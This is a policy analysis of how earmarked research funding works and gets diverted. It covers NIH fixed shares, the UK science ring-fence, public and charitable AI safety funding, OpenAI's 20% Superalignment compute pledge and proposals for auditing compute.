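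Tax relief grew from 6% of government support for research in 2004 to 18% in 2024, according to the OECD's *Government support for business R&D approaches record highs* (2026). A large profitable company can expect a subsidy of about 16% on additional eligible research spending. In an AI company, this relief could support both safety and capability research, so most of it would go wherever the company already spends most.

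Direct funding seems to influence what companies work on more than tax incentives do. OECD's *Government support and policies for sustainable innovation* found that when the proportion of firms with public innovation funding was one percentage point higher, about 2.1% more innovating firms introduced products that cut their users' carbon emissions. It found no such association for tax incentives. The link with direct funding may not be causal, because governments that fund more firms may also have stricter environmental rules.

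### What it costs to move scientists to a new topic

Directed money can change the subject of research only if scientists switch topics to get it. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how far they do. Most NIH grants fund subjects that scientists chose themselves, but the agency also requests applications on particular topics, usually offering $2 million to $3 million per request. Myers measured how similar each request was to a scientist's previous work, then looked at who applied.

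Scientists responded to money, but they responded much more to a request's similarity to their past work. A chart from the American Economic Association shows this by plotting the chance that a scientist pursues a request against both factors. To express the difference in money, Myers estimated a model of the decision to apply. The model accounts for competition, because a larger grant attracts more rivals and so lowers each applicant's chance of winning.

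Myers's 2018 working paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimates that a funder has to offer four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year, to make a scientist change direction by one standard deviation. Myers describes that change as qualitatively small. The figures imply initial funding of about $333,000 a year. If they carried over to another field, $10 million a year could support 30 scientists already working on a topic, but only seven or eight who had to move that far to reach it.

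Myers gives no figure in the published abstract but still concludes that "the switching costs of science are large". But he became more favourable to directed funding between the two versions. In 2018 he judged the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be about equal. By 2020 he thought more productive scientists might pursue the targeted grants, which could more than offset the extra expense.

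To measure productivity, Myers needed to compare similar proposals with different chances of funding. He explains in an online appendix that NIH panels review applications grouped by scientific subject, but the applications compete for money within institutes organised by disease. Two proposals that the same panel reviewed in the same year can therefore face different competition for funding.

The estimate is based on biomedical scientists' decisions about whether to apply for one kind of grant. It may not hold for doctoral students, who have less invested in a subject, or for fields in which people can change topic without new equipment. But it gives a funder reason to be suspicious when a large earmark seems to shift a whole field's research within a year, because scientists who find it hard to change their work may find it easier to describe it differently.

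An extra grant may also change less than it seems to, because unsuccessful applicants look for money elsewhere. An NIH grant worth about $1.7 million leads to only about one additional publication over five years, an increase of 7%.

### Genome ethics, AIDS and small business

When a priority receives a fixed share of a budget, its funding can grow with the budget without being renegotiated each year. That makes fixed shares the closest precedent for an AI safety earmark, including proposals to reserve a minimum share of compute. Three American examples have run long enough to compare.

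| Purpose | Share | Budget it applied to | Who set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical, legal and social research on genetics | 3% at first, later at least 5% | NIH's genome programme | The programme's director, then Congress |
| HIV/AIDS research | About 10% | All of NIH | An informal understanding between NIH and Congress |
| Research by small businesses | 1.25% in the 1980s, 3.2% from 2017 | Outside research paid for by large federal agencies | Congress |

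James Watson, the first head of NIH's genome programme, promised in 1988 to spend part of its budget on the ethical and social problems the science might cause. In 1993 Congress passed a law requiring the programme to spend at least 5% of its budget on this work. The money paid for studies of genetic privacy, informed consent, and discrimination by insurers and employers. Some of that work informed the debate that led to the 2008 federal law against genetic discrimination.

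Hardly anyone had funded such research on this scale before, so most of the money was probably additional. Critics complained that the programme was a job-creation scheme for bioethicists. A House committee raised a more serious objection in 1992, that the programme produced research but had no reliable way to turn it into policy. The programme also depended on the institution whose work it examined. The fixed share nevertheless continued after the Human Genome Project ended in 2003.

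The law sensibly lets the institute's director spend less than 5% after certifying to Congress that too few ethics proposals met the required standard. This exception keeps a fast-growing budget from forcing money into weak work, but it also gives the director a way to avoid the requirement. Another limit is that the share covers only one institute's budget. On a budget of $660 million, it would reserve $33 million, however much other institutes and private companies spent on genetics.

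By the early 1990s, AIDS research made up about a tenth of NIH's budget, and officials and legislators came to treat that existing share as a norm. When Congress doubled NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003, AIDS funding rose too, from about $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion a year. The money paid for drug development, vaccine research and large prevention trials, one of which showed that early treatment greatly reduces the chance that a patient infects a partner.

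Critics compared NIH spending on each disease with the number of deaths it caused. In 2015, NIH spent about $3 billion on HIV/AIDS, which killed about 6,500 Americans that year, and $1.2 billion on heart disease, which killed about 630,000. The comparison omits roughly a million AIDS deaths worldwide, and it treats the success of earlier research as a reason to stop funding it. A better objection is that a share based on circumstances in the early 1990s could not respond to new scientific opportunities in either field. The share also rewarded scientists who could present general work on immunity or infection as AIDS research.

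In 2015, NIH dropped its norm of reserving a fixed share of its budget for AIDS research. It named priorities for its AIDS money, including prevention, better treatments and a cure, and told scientists whose projects had only a weak connection to HIV to compete for general funds. NIH could make this change without Congress because the share had never been law.

Funding for AIDS research did not fall afterwards, but it stopped growing in step with the rest of the NIH budget. In 2023 it received about $3.3 billion, or 7%, of a budget of roughly $47 billion. A 10% share would have been $4.7 billion, which suggests that the old rule would have added roughly $1.4 billion that year. The estimate is rough because Congress had meanwhile directed large increases to other diseases, especially Alzheimer's, and might have given NIH a smaller total if a tenth of every increase had to go to AIDS.

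Congress created the small-business share in 1982, after a pilot at the National Science Foundation. Agencies with large budgets for outside research must spend a set percentage on small companies, first on short feasibility studies and then on larger development projects. Universities objected that the money would otherwise have paid for their own research.

The evidence on what the programme adds is mixed. Scott Wallsten found in 2000 that companies cut their own research spending by a dollar for each dollar they received, which would mean the awards added nothing to their total research spending. Sabrina Howell later compared companies just above and just below the cut-off for Energy Department awards. She found that the small first award roughly doubled a company's chance of attracting venture capital, while the larger second award had little effect. Investors may learn something new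 about an unknown company from an early award, whereas a later one may replace money the company could have raised anyway.

This share has grown more than the other two, probably because thousands of companies across the country have a reason to defend it. But Congress must still renew it periodically, and let its legal authority lapse on 30 September 2025 during a dispute partly over limits on repeat winners. A year later, Vedomosti's *В 2025 году на государство пришлось более 60% внутренних затрат на НИОКР* (2026) quoted an analyst who described the requirement, at about 3–4% of agencies' budgets for outside research, as if it were in force.

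A fixed share adds only the difference between the required percentage and the percentage the budget holder would have chosen anyway. If an agency would spend 4% of a $1 billion budget on a priority without a rule, a 5% minimum reserves $50 million but adds only $10 million. The AIDS share therefore added little at first and more as NIH's other priorities grew.

### The UK science ring-fence of 2010

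In October 2010, Britain's new coalition government cut most departments' budgets but ring-fenced £4.6 billion a year for science until 2014/15, a fixed sum rather than a share of the budget. The money covered research council grants, the national academies and quality-related (QR) funding for universities. Ministers did not adjust the sum for inflation, and forecasts at the time implied that it would lose about a tenth of its value.

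The ring-fence covered running costs but excluded capital, the money for buildings, laboratories and large equipment. The government planned to cut science capital by more than 40%. A university could therefore keep its researchers while their equipment aged. Over the next few years, ministers restored more than £1 billion of the capital, much of it for projects announced one at a time, such as graphene research and supercomputing. Ministers, rather than research councils, therefore chose more of what the money paid for.

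Research that other government departments commissioned also lay outside the ring-fence. A department that had to protect hospitals or benefits could cut its own studies on transport or the environment without reducing the science budget. A scientist who lost such a contract might then apply to a research council, which would have to fund any extra grants from a frozen budget.

In 2015 the British government promised to raise the protected sum, by then £4.7 billion a year, in line with inflation. It also put a new £1.5 billion fund inside the ring-fence, to be spent over five years on research into the problems of developing countries and counted towards Britain's overseas aid target. The protected total kept its value, but less of it was available for the research the ring-fence had originally covered.

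## Public and charitable money for AI safety research

AI safety researchers outside the large AI companies can draw on government budgets, competitive grants, charitable gifts and donated compute. These sources differ in who may change the purpose of the money and in how easily an outsider would notice the change. The table describes the design of seven of them and the ways each could most easily be diverted, whether or not this has happened.

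| Source | Design | Routes most open |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Budget line for one government body | Withdrawal, including a change of remit |
| Alignment Project | Pooled fund that awards project grants | Substitution by donors or recipients |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Non-binding ceiling within an agency's lump sum | Reallocation |
| Singapore's public AI research money | Broad fund with no published division | Reallocation |
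| Nvidia's pledge to UK researchers | Compute earmarked for safety and security | Substitution and relabelling |
| OpenAI Foundation | General money that the foundation directs | Reallocation |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Broad fund that the company owns | Withdrawal and reallocation |

### The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most powerful AI models and studies how to reduce their risks. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes it as a directorate of DSIT, the British science department, so its money is part of the department's budget and ministers can set its priorities.

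In 2025 the government promised AISI £240 million, out of £2 billion for a wider AI plan. DSIT (2025) divided this into £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, to "maintain current operations". AISI had £66 million in 2025/26, so this was a 9% cut before inflation. If prices rose by 2% a year, AISI's budget would buy 16% less in 2029/30 than in 2025/26, even though DSIT expected its total research budget to grow faster than inflation.

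In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for AISI. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the Chancellor included the sum in his Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says AISI will use the money to test new systems, study their risks and develop technical standards. Hürriyet Daily News links the decision to security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing.

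The Treasury's announcement gives no period for the £120 million. Spread over the three years from 2027/28, it would add £40 million a year and bring AISI's annual budget to £100 million. Spread over five years, it would add only £24 million a year. Either way, the money is fully additional only if DSIT keeps paying the original £60 million a year. DSIT's power to drop disappointing investments also applies to AISI.

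The Treasury listed the £120 million alongside £295 million for other AI security projects. These include a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, a centre to find weaknesses in computer systems, and AI tools for cyber defence. They may make the country safer, but most of them use AI against other threats instead of making AI systems less dangerous. Counting the whole £415 million as safety research would make the increase look more than three times as large as AISI's share.

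AISI is also a test of whether funding can continue while its purpose changes. In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflects the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI also gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office.

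The government denied that this was a change of direction. In *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that these had always been the team's priorities and that its work did not centre on bias or freedom of speech. Fortune (2025) reported that AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, also said it had focused on security from the start. But The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes critics worried by the move away from safety, including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology.

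The evidence since then suggests that AISI's remit narrowed in one area and widened in another, while research on dangerous AI behaviour continued. Kyle warned in his statement that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. One of the renamed institute's first grant programmes offered up to £200,000 per project from a total of £5 million (SC Magazine UK, *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*). Hogarth named human oversight of autonomous systems as one of its subjects. In October 2025, a minister still listed risks from autonomous systems as part of AISI's work (Lloyd, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Another minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the government particularly supported AISI's work on alignment, the effort to make advanced AI systems act as people intend (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*).

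These are mostly the government's descriptions of its own policy, and they don't show how much AISI spends on each subject. If the criminal misuse team cost £6 million a year, it would take a tenth of the original £60 million budget, but the published total would stay the same. Because the budget is set for an organisation, not an activity, ministers can change what the money is spent on without changing the amount. A breakdown of staff or spending by subject would show whether they had done so.

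### The Alignment Project

AISI also runs the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to work on alignment. Several donors contribute to a common fund, which awards grants through a single selection process. DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced in February 2026 that more than £27 million was available and that the first grants would go to 60 projects in eight countries. DSIT planned to open a second round that summer.

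Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million and may also get compute and expert advice, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The average grant would be £450,000 if the first 60 projects received the whole £27 million, and lower if some of that money is for the second round.

Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists the project's supporters, including UKRI, an Australian government department, non-profits such as Schmidt Sciences and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, and companies such as Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. An expert advisory board that includes the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Zico Kolter leads the project, while AISI oversees the grants through its existing process. Renaissance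 Philanthropy, a charity, administers OpenAI's contribution.

OpenAI says its gift allows the project to support more proposals and does not influence how it selects them. The claim about influence is plausible because a donor to a pooled fund can't direct its money to a favourite proposal. But a donor that provides a fifth of the money can decline to give again, so the people who choose projects have a reason to avoid ones that might embarrass it. Conflict-of-interest rules and published reasons for each award would be better evidence of independence than a donor's assurance.

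Whether the gift supports more projects also depends on what the other donors do. OpenAI's money would pay for about 12 projects at £450,000 each. If another donor responds by giving £2 million less, the fund supports only eight more projects than it would have without the gift. Each donor can truthfully say that all its money went to alignment research, even if some gifts replaced others.

Researchers can also substitute grant money for existing spending, but probably less than the governments that receive health aid can. Many of the topics, such as cryptography and computational complexity applied to alignment, come from fields where a department may have had little AI safety spending for a grant to replace. A university with an established alignment group could more easily use a grant to pay someone it already employs.

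### The US centre at NIST

AISI's closest American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. For fiscal year 2026, NIST (2025) requested $831.9 million for the whole agency, a cut of about $628 million, but Congress provided $1.847 billion, according to a House Appropriations Committee summary.

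In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations wrote to the committee's leaders (ARI, 2026). They described $55 million of NIST's money as going to AI research and measurement, including $10 million allocated to CAISI. Neither figure appears under NIST's heading in the text of US Congress' *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), which became law that January.

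Both figures come from the explanatory statement that accompanied the bill, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. The statement provides "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI work but "up to" $10 million for CAISI, so NIST could spend $53 million on other AI research and $2 million on CAISI and still comply with both provisions.

The bill sets much firmer terms for some of NIST's other money, as the table shows.

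| Money | Amount | Where Congress set the amount | Effect of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local projects in NIST's main research account | $405.3 million | Bill, which refers to a table in the statement | Fixed sum that NIST may not transfer |
| Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership | $175 million | Bill | Fixed sum |
| NIST's AI research and measurement | $55 million | Explanatory statement | Minimum |
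| CAISI | $10 million | Explanatory statement | Maximum |

Congress can give an explanatory statement legal force. The same bill requires the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration to follow tables in the statement for about $4.9 billion, but it has no similar clause for NIST's AI money. Section 4, a general provision, gives the whole statement the same standing as one from a conference committee, where the two houses settle their differences. Congress kept section 4 in the final act, but it probably doesn't make each sum enforceable in court, because the Supreme Court distinguished between statutes and reports in Lincoln v. Vigil.

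The statement still has political force. Federal Budget IQ notes that agencies must submit spending plans within 45 days and need approval from the appropriations committees before they cut or repurpose a listed programme. Congressional staff also use the statement as a record of what Congress provided. The House Science Committee (2026), for example, took its enacted figures for the White House science office from it for a July 2026 hearing. These checks should help protect the $55 million minimum, but they help CAISI much less, because its funding is set as a maximum and a small budget would not breach it.

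Local projects also make NIST's overall increase misleading. The main research account received $1.249 billion, apparently the sum that Federal Budget IQ reports as $392 million more than the previous year. But $405 million of it is for projects that members of Congress requested, and the previous year's funding included no such projects. They therefore seem to have taken the whole increase and left about $13 million less for NIST's own research.

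The account has one strong protection against withdrawal. Its money remains available until NIST spends it, so a pocket rescission would not work.

For fiscal year 2027, ARI and the other signatories asked Congress for more than the 2026 amounts, and the House Appropriations Committee (2026) issued its report on the 2027 bill in May. A requirement in the act to spend at least $10 million on CAISI would protect it better than permission in the statement to spend up to $20 million.

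### Singapore's undisclosed allocations

Singapore's government has committed more than S$1 billion to public AI research from 2025 to 2030. In February 2026, He Ting Ru, a member of parliament, asked how it would divide the money between fundamental research, applied research and training, and on what principles. The digital ministry (MDDI, 2026) answered that it generally doesn't disclose precise allocations because it wants to respond to new opportunities. It relies on experts and established procedures to decide how to divide the money.

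The ministry's defence is the usual case for flexible funding, which is stronger in AI than in most fields because research needs change quickly. Neither the question nor the answer mentioned safety. But if the ministry privately planned to spend S$50 million on safety research and then spent S$10 million, outsiders could not detect the change because they would have no published figure for comparison.

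The ministry could be less secretive and still keep its freedom to move money if it published what it spent on each area at the end of the year. Britain publishes a sum for one organisation and the United States publishes one for a subject, so outsiders in both countries at least know when the headline amount has changed. Publishing its spending might also help the ministry keep that freedom, as the history of the 1981 US block grants suggests.

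### Compute as a gift

Donors can also give researchers computing resources instead of money. In October 2026 Nvidia, which designs many of the chips used to train AI models, pledged $250 million over five years to British research. Asianet Newsable reports that the company will provide $50 million a year in computing resources for research on the safety and security of agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy.

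Most of the compute will go to the wider research community, with a portion for Imperial College London and two laboratories whose aims go beyond safety. The British Open-Ended Learning and Discovery Lab, led by the University of Oxford, develops ways for AI systems to learn, adapt and work alongside people. The Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab, led by University College London, explores new open-source AI designs and ways to make AI more accessible. Imperial will work on safety engineering and robotics.

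Nvidia says researchers will use the compute only for safety and security, but that condition doesn't cover the laboratories' other compute. Suppose a laboratory has $10 million of compute a year and uses $2 million of it for safety research. If Nvidia gives it another $1 million for safety, the laboratory can move half of its safety work onto Nvidia's machines and use the freed capacity to train more capable systems. It would meet Nvidia's condition while doing no more safety research than before.

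A small university group with no compute of its own can't do this. If it has enough staff, any experiment it runs on Nvidia's machines is likely to be one that wouldn't have happened otherwise. The money for the wider community may therefore add more safety research per dollar than the portion for established laboratories. Nvidia could test this by asking the larger recipients how much compute they used for safety research in the year before the gift.

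Laboratories with broad research programmes can also more easily relabel capabilities work as safety research. A project that helps an AI system adapt to new situations could make it more reliable or simply more capable, and a laboratory that wants the compute has a reason to emphasise reliability in its application.

The dollar value of a gift of compute also depends on how the donor prices it. A $50 million gift provides 25 million chip-hours at $2 an hour, but half as many at $4. If the donor values its service at the retail price, the gift costs the donor less than the stated amount. Researchers comparing such pledges need to know the number and type of chips and the hours of access, as well as the dollar total.

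Smaller gifts of this kind are often tied to the donor's own product. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The credits are for Tinker, the company's model-training service. A group that already pays for Tinker can use the credits instead and spend the savings on anything. Other groups would find the credits hard to divert, but they would also struggle to use them for what they may need most, such as salaries. Britain's new biosecurity laboratory expects much larger credits, with up to £200 million in access to AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic, twice its £100 million in public money.

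### Restricted and unrestricted gifts

Charities call an earmarked gift restricted and a general-purpose gift unrestricted. How much a restriction matters depends on what else the recipient does. An institute that works only on AI safety will spend an unrestricted gift on safety because it has no other programme, while a university could spend the same gift on something unrelated, such as a sports centre.

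Restrictions on gifts can harm an organisation that works only on safety. Suppose an institute has $4 million, all restricted to named research projects, and discovers that its computer security is too weak to handle a company's unreleased model. It may need $300,000 for security before any of the projects can continue, but have no money it can legally use for this. An unrestricted gift lets it fix the problem. The donor relies on the institute's narrow mission to keep the money on safety, and so should worry more about a change of mission than about individual purchases.

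A donor can also restrict a gift to a field and let someone else choose the projects, as OpenAI did with its contribution to the Alignment Project. This arrangement keeps the money within alignment research without requiring the donor to know which proposals are best.

### Foundations funded by AI company shares

AI companies have promised much larger sums through charitable bodies that own their shares. *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025) announced that OpenAI's non-profit would hold a stake worth more than $100 billion in the business while keeping control of it. The non-profit's first grant programme, worth $50 million, covered public understanding of AI, community innovation and economic opportunity, but not safety research.

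The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has since committed at least $1 billion. This minimum is less than 1% of its stake, which is worth over $100 billion. Safety research is guaranteed none of the money unless the foundation reserves some for it, because a foundation with several causes can move money between them and still meet its total commitment. To judge the OpenAI Foundation's support for safety research, outsiders would need a separate figure for safety grants and a list of recipients.

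Owning the shares also gives a foundation a financial interest in the company its grantees may criticise. If a safety study delayed a product and lowered the value of a $100 billion stake by 1%, the foundation would lose $1 billion on paper, as much as the minimum it has promised to give away. It might support the study anyway, since its mission is to make sure advanced AI benefits everyone. But the grants would be better protected from this conflict if an independent body awarded them.

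Anthropic announced a similar source of money on 18 October 2026. Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders approve. The fund would receive another 2% of Anthropic's shares for every 50% that the company's value rises above a baseline, but only if the board agrees. Anthropic has not yet disclosed the baseline.

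Anthropic's announcement of the fund does not reserve any money for safety research. The company's blog post, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock to a new ‘public benefit’*, mentions large donations to non-profits, which could fund safety research, and direct payments to specific populations. Its example of a problem that might need "bolder approaches" is AI's effect on jobs, for which the company has already committed $200 million.

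Even so, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the share contribution in October 2026 when he defended the company's safety record against a critic. According to a summary in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, the contribution was on a list of steps that Amodei called costly to Anthropic and good for safety. The gift is costly, but its effect on safety depends on grants that the fund has yet to make.

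The fund's structure could also allow Anthropic to withdraw its support. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that the fund would be a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic. A parent company can usually replace the managers of such a company and change its priorities, unless the subsidiary's rules prevent this. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations, and says it will publish more about the fund's governance rules. Those rules will show whether a future board could redirect the money when profits fall or investors complain.

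Anthropic also says that roughly 20% of its shares will go to public purposes. The fund accounts for a quarter of that. The rest comes from the co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth and from a programme that matches employees' donations of shares. These donors may choose different causes, so the 20% figure shows the scale of possible giving but gives little indication of how much any one priority would receive.

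To guarantee money for safety research, Anthropic could write a set-aside into the fund's governing documents and let only an outside body change it. Setting aside 10% of the fund would give safety research the value of half a percent of the company's shares. That value would rise and fall with the share price, so paying for long projects would also require selling some shares early and keeping the proceeds in cash or other investments.

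## Safety budgets inside AI companies

When an AI company pays for its own safety research, it is both the funder and the recipient, so there is no grant agreement and no donor who can ask for the money back. The managers who divide the company's resources, much of which is compute, can at most ring-fence a share for safety, and they can usually move that share later.

### One pool of compute

The same chips can be used to answer customers' questions, train stronger models or run safety experiments. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool". The phrase comes from Anthropic's S-1 dated 26 October 2026, the registration statement a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public.

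Anthropic buys most of its compute under multi-year contracts, well before using it. The total is nearly fixed over a few months, so a new safety experiment has to displace other work unless the company rents more compute at short notice. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that renting this way typically costs more per unit.

Running experiments on compute that could serve customers is expensive. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in revenue and spent $2.38 billion serving customers, or about $6.80 of revenue for each dollar spent. Customers want more compute than Anthropic has, so an experiment that takes $1 million of compute from them could cost almost $7 million in sales. Taking the compute from model training loses no immediate sales but delays the next model. Gan infers from the filing that Anthropic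 sells less compute than customers would buy so that it can keep some for research, which would mean its managers value research compute more than the sales they give up for it.

Chips are not perfectly interchangeable, though. The filing warns that Anthropic could end up with leased or dedicated infrastructure that doesn't suit its needs. A safety team could therefore receive its full nominal share in chips that no other team wants.

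### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways to control superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system smarter than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist at the time, led it with Jan Leike, a longtime researcher at the company. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*).

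That November Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board. Sutskever never went back to work, though he did not formally leave the company until May 2024. Leike resigned two days after him. OpenAI then told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company.

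A few days later, Kahn reported in Fortune that the team had never received anything close to the promised compute. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity in between. About six unnamed people familiar with the team said that its regular budget was far below the pledge and that managers routinely refused its flex requests. They said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Fortune.

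Leike publicly supported part of this account. He wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but he gave no figures. The claims about the team's share of compute and who refused its requests therefore rest on anonymous sources whose positions readers cannot check. These sources had a reason to stay anonymous, because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time threatened former employees with losing their shares if they criticised the company. Altman said OpenAI had never enforced that clause and was changing it.

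Five sources said the team's access to compute got worse after the attempt to dismiss Altman, while another said the team had struggled from the start. The sources said Sutskever had been the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. If the five are right, the team's budget depended heavily on his standing, but the pledge may never have had much effect on the quarterly budgets if the team struggled from the start.

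OpenAI's managers refused the team's requests for particular experiments while the team was far below its promised share of chips. A team of 25 may not be able to use a fifth of a large company's chips straight away, which could be an innocent reason to start small but would not explain the refusals. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

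In the summer of 2024, OpenAI told US senators in a letter that it was still upholding its commitment of at least 20% of the compute it had secured to AI safety over several years. It said the commitment had always covered safety work across the company. The 2023 announcement partly supports this. In it, OpenAI promised the compute to superintelligence alignment and said that many teams would contribute, with the new team as its main bet on basic research.

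But "AI safety" is much broader than superintelligence alignment. Stopping a current chatbot from helping with fraud counts as AI safety but may do little to control a system smarter than its makers. In its answer about the pledge, OpenAI also gave no figure for the compute safety work had received so far, so the senators could not check the pledge under either definition.

### What 20% could mean

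One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never explained how it would calculate the 20%. The team didn't know whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the compute in the fourth year.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 amounts to 100 units of capacity, and that capacity doubles every year from 100 units in the first year to 200 in the second, 400 in the third and 800 in the fourth. The table shows the share of each year's capacity that safety research would receive under four readings of the pledge.

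| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 80 |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% | 0.6% | 20 |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 2.1% | 20 |
| 20% of each year's capacity | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 300 |

The pledge covered only compute "secured to date", so it was not a pledge of "20% of OpenAI's compute", as some people remember it and as the last row assumes. Of the three readings that fit the wording, the most generous provides 80 units, about 5% of the company's capacity over the four years. The other two provide 20 units each, or 1.3%.

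Capacity may more than double each year. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure quadrupled between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion, according to Gan. If capacity quadrupled every year, 20 units would fall from 20% of it in the first year to 0.3% in the fourth.

"Secured" is also ambiguous, because it could include chips on order or only those already running. If 60 of the 100 units were running in July 2023 and the other 40 were on order, the pledge would have been 20 units under the first reading, a third of the chips OpenAI could use at the time, and 12 units under the second.

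The third row also shows why nobody could prove in 2024 that OpenAI had broken its promise. The four years run until July 2027, and a company that provides almost nothing for three years can still deliver the full amount in the fourth. Waiting may also save it money. If the price of computing falls by 30% a year, a unit in the fourth year costs about a third of what it costs in the first.

Delay may be bad for safety even if the company eventually delivers all the compute. Gan models a company whose safety research reduces all later risk, so earlier findings protect for longer. For the same loss of service to customers, the chance of catastrophe is 58% if safety gets a constant share of compute, and 51% if it starts with more than a third and then tapers off. These figures are not forecasts, because the model assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if the company goes at full speed, but they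 suggest that the timing of the compute matters as well as the amount.

### What makes a pledge checkable

Outsiders can check a pledge only if it specifies the base, the period, the recipient, the method of measurement and the remedy if it is broken. The table compares OpenAI's promise with a hypothetical pledge that specifies all five.

| Term | OpenAI's pledge | A checkable pledge |
|---|---|---|
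| Base | Compute secured by July 2023, quantity unstated | All compute the company uses in each quarter |
| Period | Four years, with no yearly amounts | 10% in every quarter until the end of 2030 |
| Recipient | Superintelligence alignment, later described as AI safety | Named teams, and a successor if one closes |
| Measurement | No clear method, according to an unnamed source | Usage logs that an outside auditor samples |
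| Remedy | None in the promise itself | Missing compute due within the next quarter, plus a tenth |

The hypothetical pledge is a share of current compute because AI companies grow quickly. It sets amounts quarterly, as OpenAI did in its budgets, so a shortfall would be visible within months.

If a pledge of compute names only a team, the company can end it by closing the team. A pledge that names only a purpose survives a reorganisation, but the company can later interpret the purpose more broadly. Naming both, and specifying who inherits the compute if the team closes, keeps the pledge in force after a closure and leaves less room for reinterpretation.

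*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and that an independent auditor verify the figures. In the full proposal, published under the same title (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a company first builds a database of every job it runs, recording the hours on each type of chip, the kind of work, the user, the model and the data. It then weights the different chips, sorts the jobs into capability work and other work, and publishes the totals. Weighting would also expose a company that gave its safety team only old or unsuitable chips.

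Companies need a rule that people can apply consistently to decide which work counts as capability research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, argue that reasonable experts should largely agree on how to classify a job. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than fail to count actual capability research.

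Even a careful audit may be too imprecise to verify a small safety budget. Dean and Larsen think the basic method would fail against a company with strong reasons to cheat, but that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%. If they mean 6% of all compute, an audit could confirm that a company had roughly kept a promise of 20%, but not distinguish a safety budget of 5% from none.

An enforceable remedy is the hardest term for a company to accept because it takes the final decision away from managers. A public promise usually gives no one the right to enforce it, much like the committee reports in Lincoln v. Vigil. A company could instead contract to supply a set amount of compute each quarter to an outside research institute, which could sue if the compute did not arrive.

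### Anthropic's compute accounts

Anthropic's registration statement discloses a lot about the company's compute without revealing its safety budget. The table gives figures that Tom's Hardware took from the filing, except for the last two rows, which are Tom's Hardware's estimates. Percentages are shares of the total.

| Spending on compute and infrastructure | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
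|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

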